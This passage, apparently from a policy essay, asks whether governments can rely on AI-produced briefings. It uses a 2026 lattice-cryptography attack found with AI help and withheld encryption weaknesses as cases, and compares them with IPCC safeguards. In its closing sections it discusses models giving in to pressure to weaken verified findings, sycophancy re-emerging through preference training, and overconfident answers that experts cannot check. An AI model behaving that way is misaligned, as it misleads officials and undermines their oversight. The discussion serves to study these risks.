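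The headline of NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) is an accurate one-line version, but it reduces nearly all of those conditions to the word "theoretical". An official who read only that line might halt the move to the new standards, which is the opposite of what CIRG advises. An official who relied on The Record's headline, that the discovery is not a threat, might ignore CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level an application can support and to combine different kinds of encryption.

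A more technical line would not help much. CIRG calls the attack "quasi-polynomial", which for this kind of lattice means that the number of steps is roughly

*n*^(*c* log *n*)

where *c* is a constant that the term leaves open. With *n* at 256 and logarithms to base 2, this equals 2^(64*c*). If *c* were 1, the attack would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, a number that large conventional computers can manage. If *c* were 16, it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and nobody could ever complete it. "Quasi-polynomial" describes both equally well, so the official needs the cost for the systems actually in use.

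Outsiders could assess the result because Anthropic had published it in full. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A reader can then trust the proof without following it, but still has to know exactly what it proves. Martin reports that Lean confirms the proofs of the formally stated results, but that only AI models had compared those formal statements with the papers. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) had pointed out in July that such proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. An SPM can likewise misstate an IPCC chapter that has no errors.

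In this case, experts could still check the results. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR, and on 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. But CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, so even the human assessment relied partly on AI. The attack is so far from practical that a moderate error in the estimate would not change the conclusion, but such an error might have mattered if the attack had been close to practical.

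### An assurance with the methods withheld

Outsiders could assess far less of the next announcement. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the following day that they did not. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the British agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but would not name the algorithms.

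On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement of five short paragraphs. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

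*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, is organised around practical questions, such as which standards the result concerns and what users of those standards should do. The table covers similar questions for both discoveries. The choice of questions is based on an inference about what an official would need to know before relying on a one-line summary.

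| Question | Lattice attack, published 30 November | Weaknesses in the joint statement of 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it concern? | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory | Some that protect the internet, not named |
| Does it need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not public |
| What would an attack cost today? | Far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations | Not public |
| Could the attack improve? | Probably, though perhaps not enough to matter | Not public |
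| Who outside the company has assessed it? | CIRG and NIST, by name | The UK agency calls it valid, but details of any assessment are not public |
| What did the search fail to break? | Unstructured lattices, and all mainstream lattice systems using conventional computers | Not public |
| What should users do? | Continue the move to the new standards | Speed it up |

Without these answers, experts tried to work out the weaknesses from the wording of official documents. The NSA had told operators of sensitive systems to look for certain algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, warned that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily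 insecure. He also noted that people had taken the same NSA statement to mean "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" or "It depends".

NIST's assurance was also easy to misapply. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that NIST's confidence seems to concern the published lattice work, not the secret discoveries. A briefing that put "NIST remains confident" next to the news of the weaknesses would mislead readers, even though both statements are true.

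The wording of the public assurances also varied. The US agencies stated that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Taken literally, that would still be true if the threat were immediate but limited to a few targets, or widespread but years away. Whitehouse's version, "there is no immediate threat", rules out an immediate threat even to a few targets. The agencies may have meant the same thing, but a delegate in an approval plenary could have asked them whether they did.

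The joint statement was probably a negotiated simplification too, since Anthropic and OpenAI consulted closely with the US government on what to disclose and when. But only one government took part, in private, and other readers received the result without the underlying report. There is a good reason for this, because the full methods could help attackers, and the companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

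Both companies are bringing forward the move of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. The British agency also knew of the discovery but left its timetable unchanged, with the highest-priority systems due to move by the end of 2030. Its systems may face different risks, or it may have thought the existing deadline was early enough. An official in a third country cannot tell from the public record which timetable to follow.

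### Which of the IPCC's safeguards would survive

An SPM has three protections that bear on AI briefings. Other experts can check it against the chapters, its many authors hold differing views, and people who know the evidence defend it aloud. We can only infer from the evidence above how well each would work for AI, which depends on whether human experts can follow the reasoning.

If a model summarises research by people, its summary can still be checked against the underlying chapters, as summaries are now. Checking will take as much effort as it does now, and PBL's analysts found that effort considerable when they traced 32 statements to their sources. The most likely failure is that nobody makes the effort, because the briefing took seconds to produce.

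If the reasoning is beyond human experts, they can still check a sample of it, but this works less well. The findings in an SPM are largely separate, so PBL could find one error and still trust most of the rest. But a single wrong step can invalidate a long argument. If one of its 1,000 steps is wrong and experts check 20 at random, they have a 2% chance of finding the error.

Some results can be checked without anyone following the argument. *Some notes about anthropics new results* gives the example of an attack on a weakened version of the encryption scheme HAWK. The attack runs in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check the proof while people check the statement. Most advice to governments cannot be checked in these ways. Nobody can write "this tax will not cause a recession" as a theorem, and the government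 has to decide before the outcome is known.

Officials could try to replace the variety of authors by consulting several models. Suppose each of five models misses a given error 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all five will miss it in only 0.03% of cases. But if every model misses the same 10% of errors, at least that share will get through, however many models officials consult. Models with similar training data and methods could easily share such weaknesses. The 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested came from six developers, yet as a group they assigned higher numbers to probability words than people do.

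IPCC authors also come from different disciplines and countries, and some of them want to prove their colleagues wrong. Developers could imitate part of this by training models to look for each other's mistakes. That would help most when people can tell which model is right. When they can't, they may pick the more persuasive one, and training on their choices would bring back sycophancy.

Spoken defence seems at first to be the easiest safeguard to keep, because an AI system could improve on the plenary in some respects. A model can answer questions at any hour, and it can answer every delegation at once, including small ones that cannot attend parallel meetings. Officials could also ask it follow-up questions that they would be embarrassed to put to a scientist in front of 100 governments.

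An author's answers are useful in the plenary because others in the room know the literature and would notice a bluff. Petridis and colleagues review earlier research which found that models' stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum, whether or not the answer was correct. Newer models may be better at this. Even so, an official who cannot check any of a model's answers learns mainly that the model can produce them.

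IPCC authors can also refuse to weaken a finding, and they have done so by insisting on the evidence or threatening to resign. That safeguard is lost if an AI model softens a sentence when an official presses it to. Before a government uses the system, developers can test for this by having people press it to weaken findings that experts have verified, then counting how often it does. If no expert can evaluate the evidence, the same count would not show whether the model was giving in to pressure or correcting a mistake.
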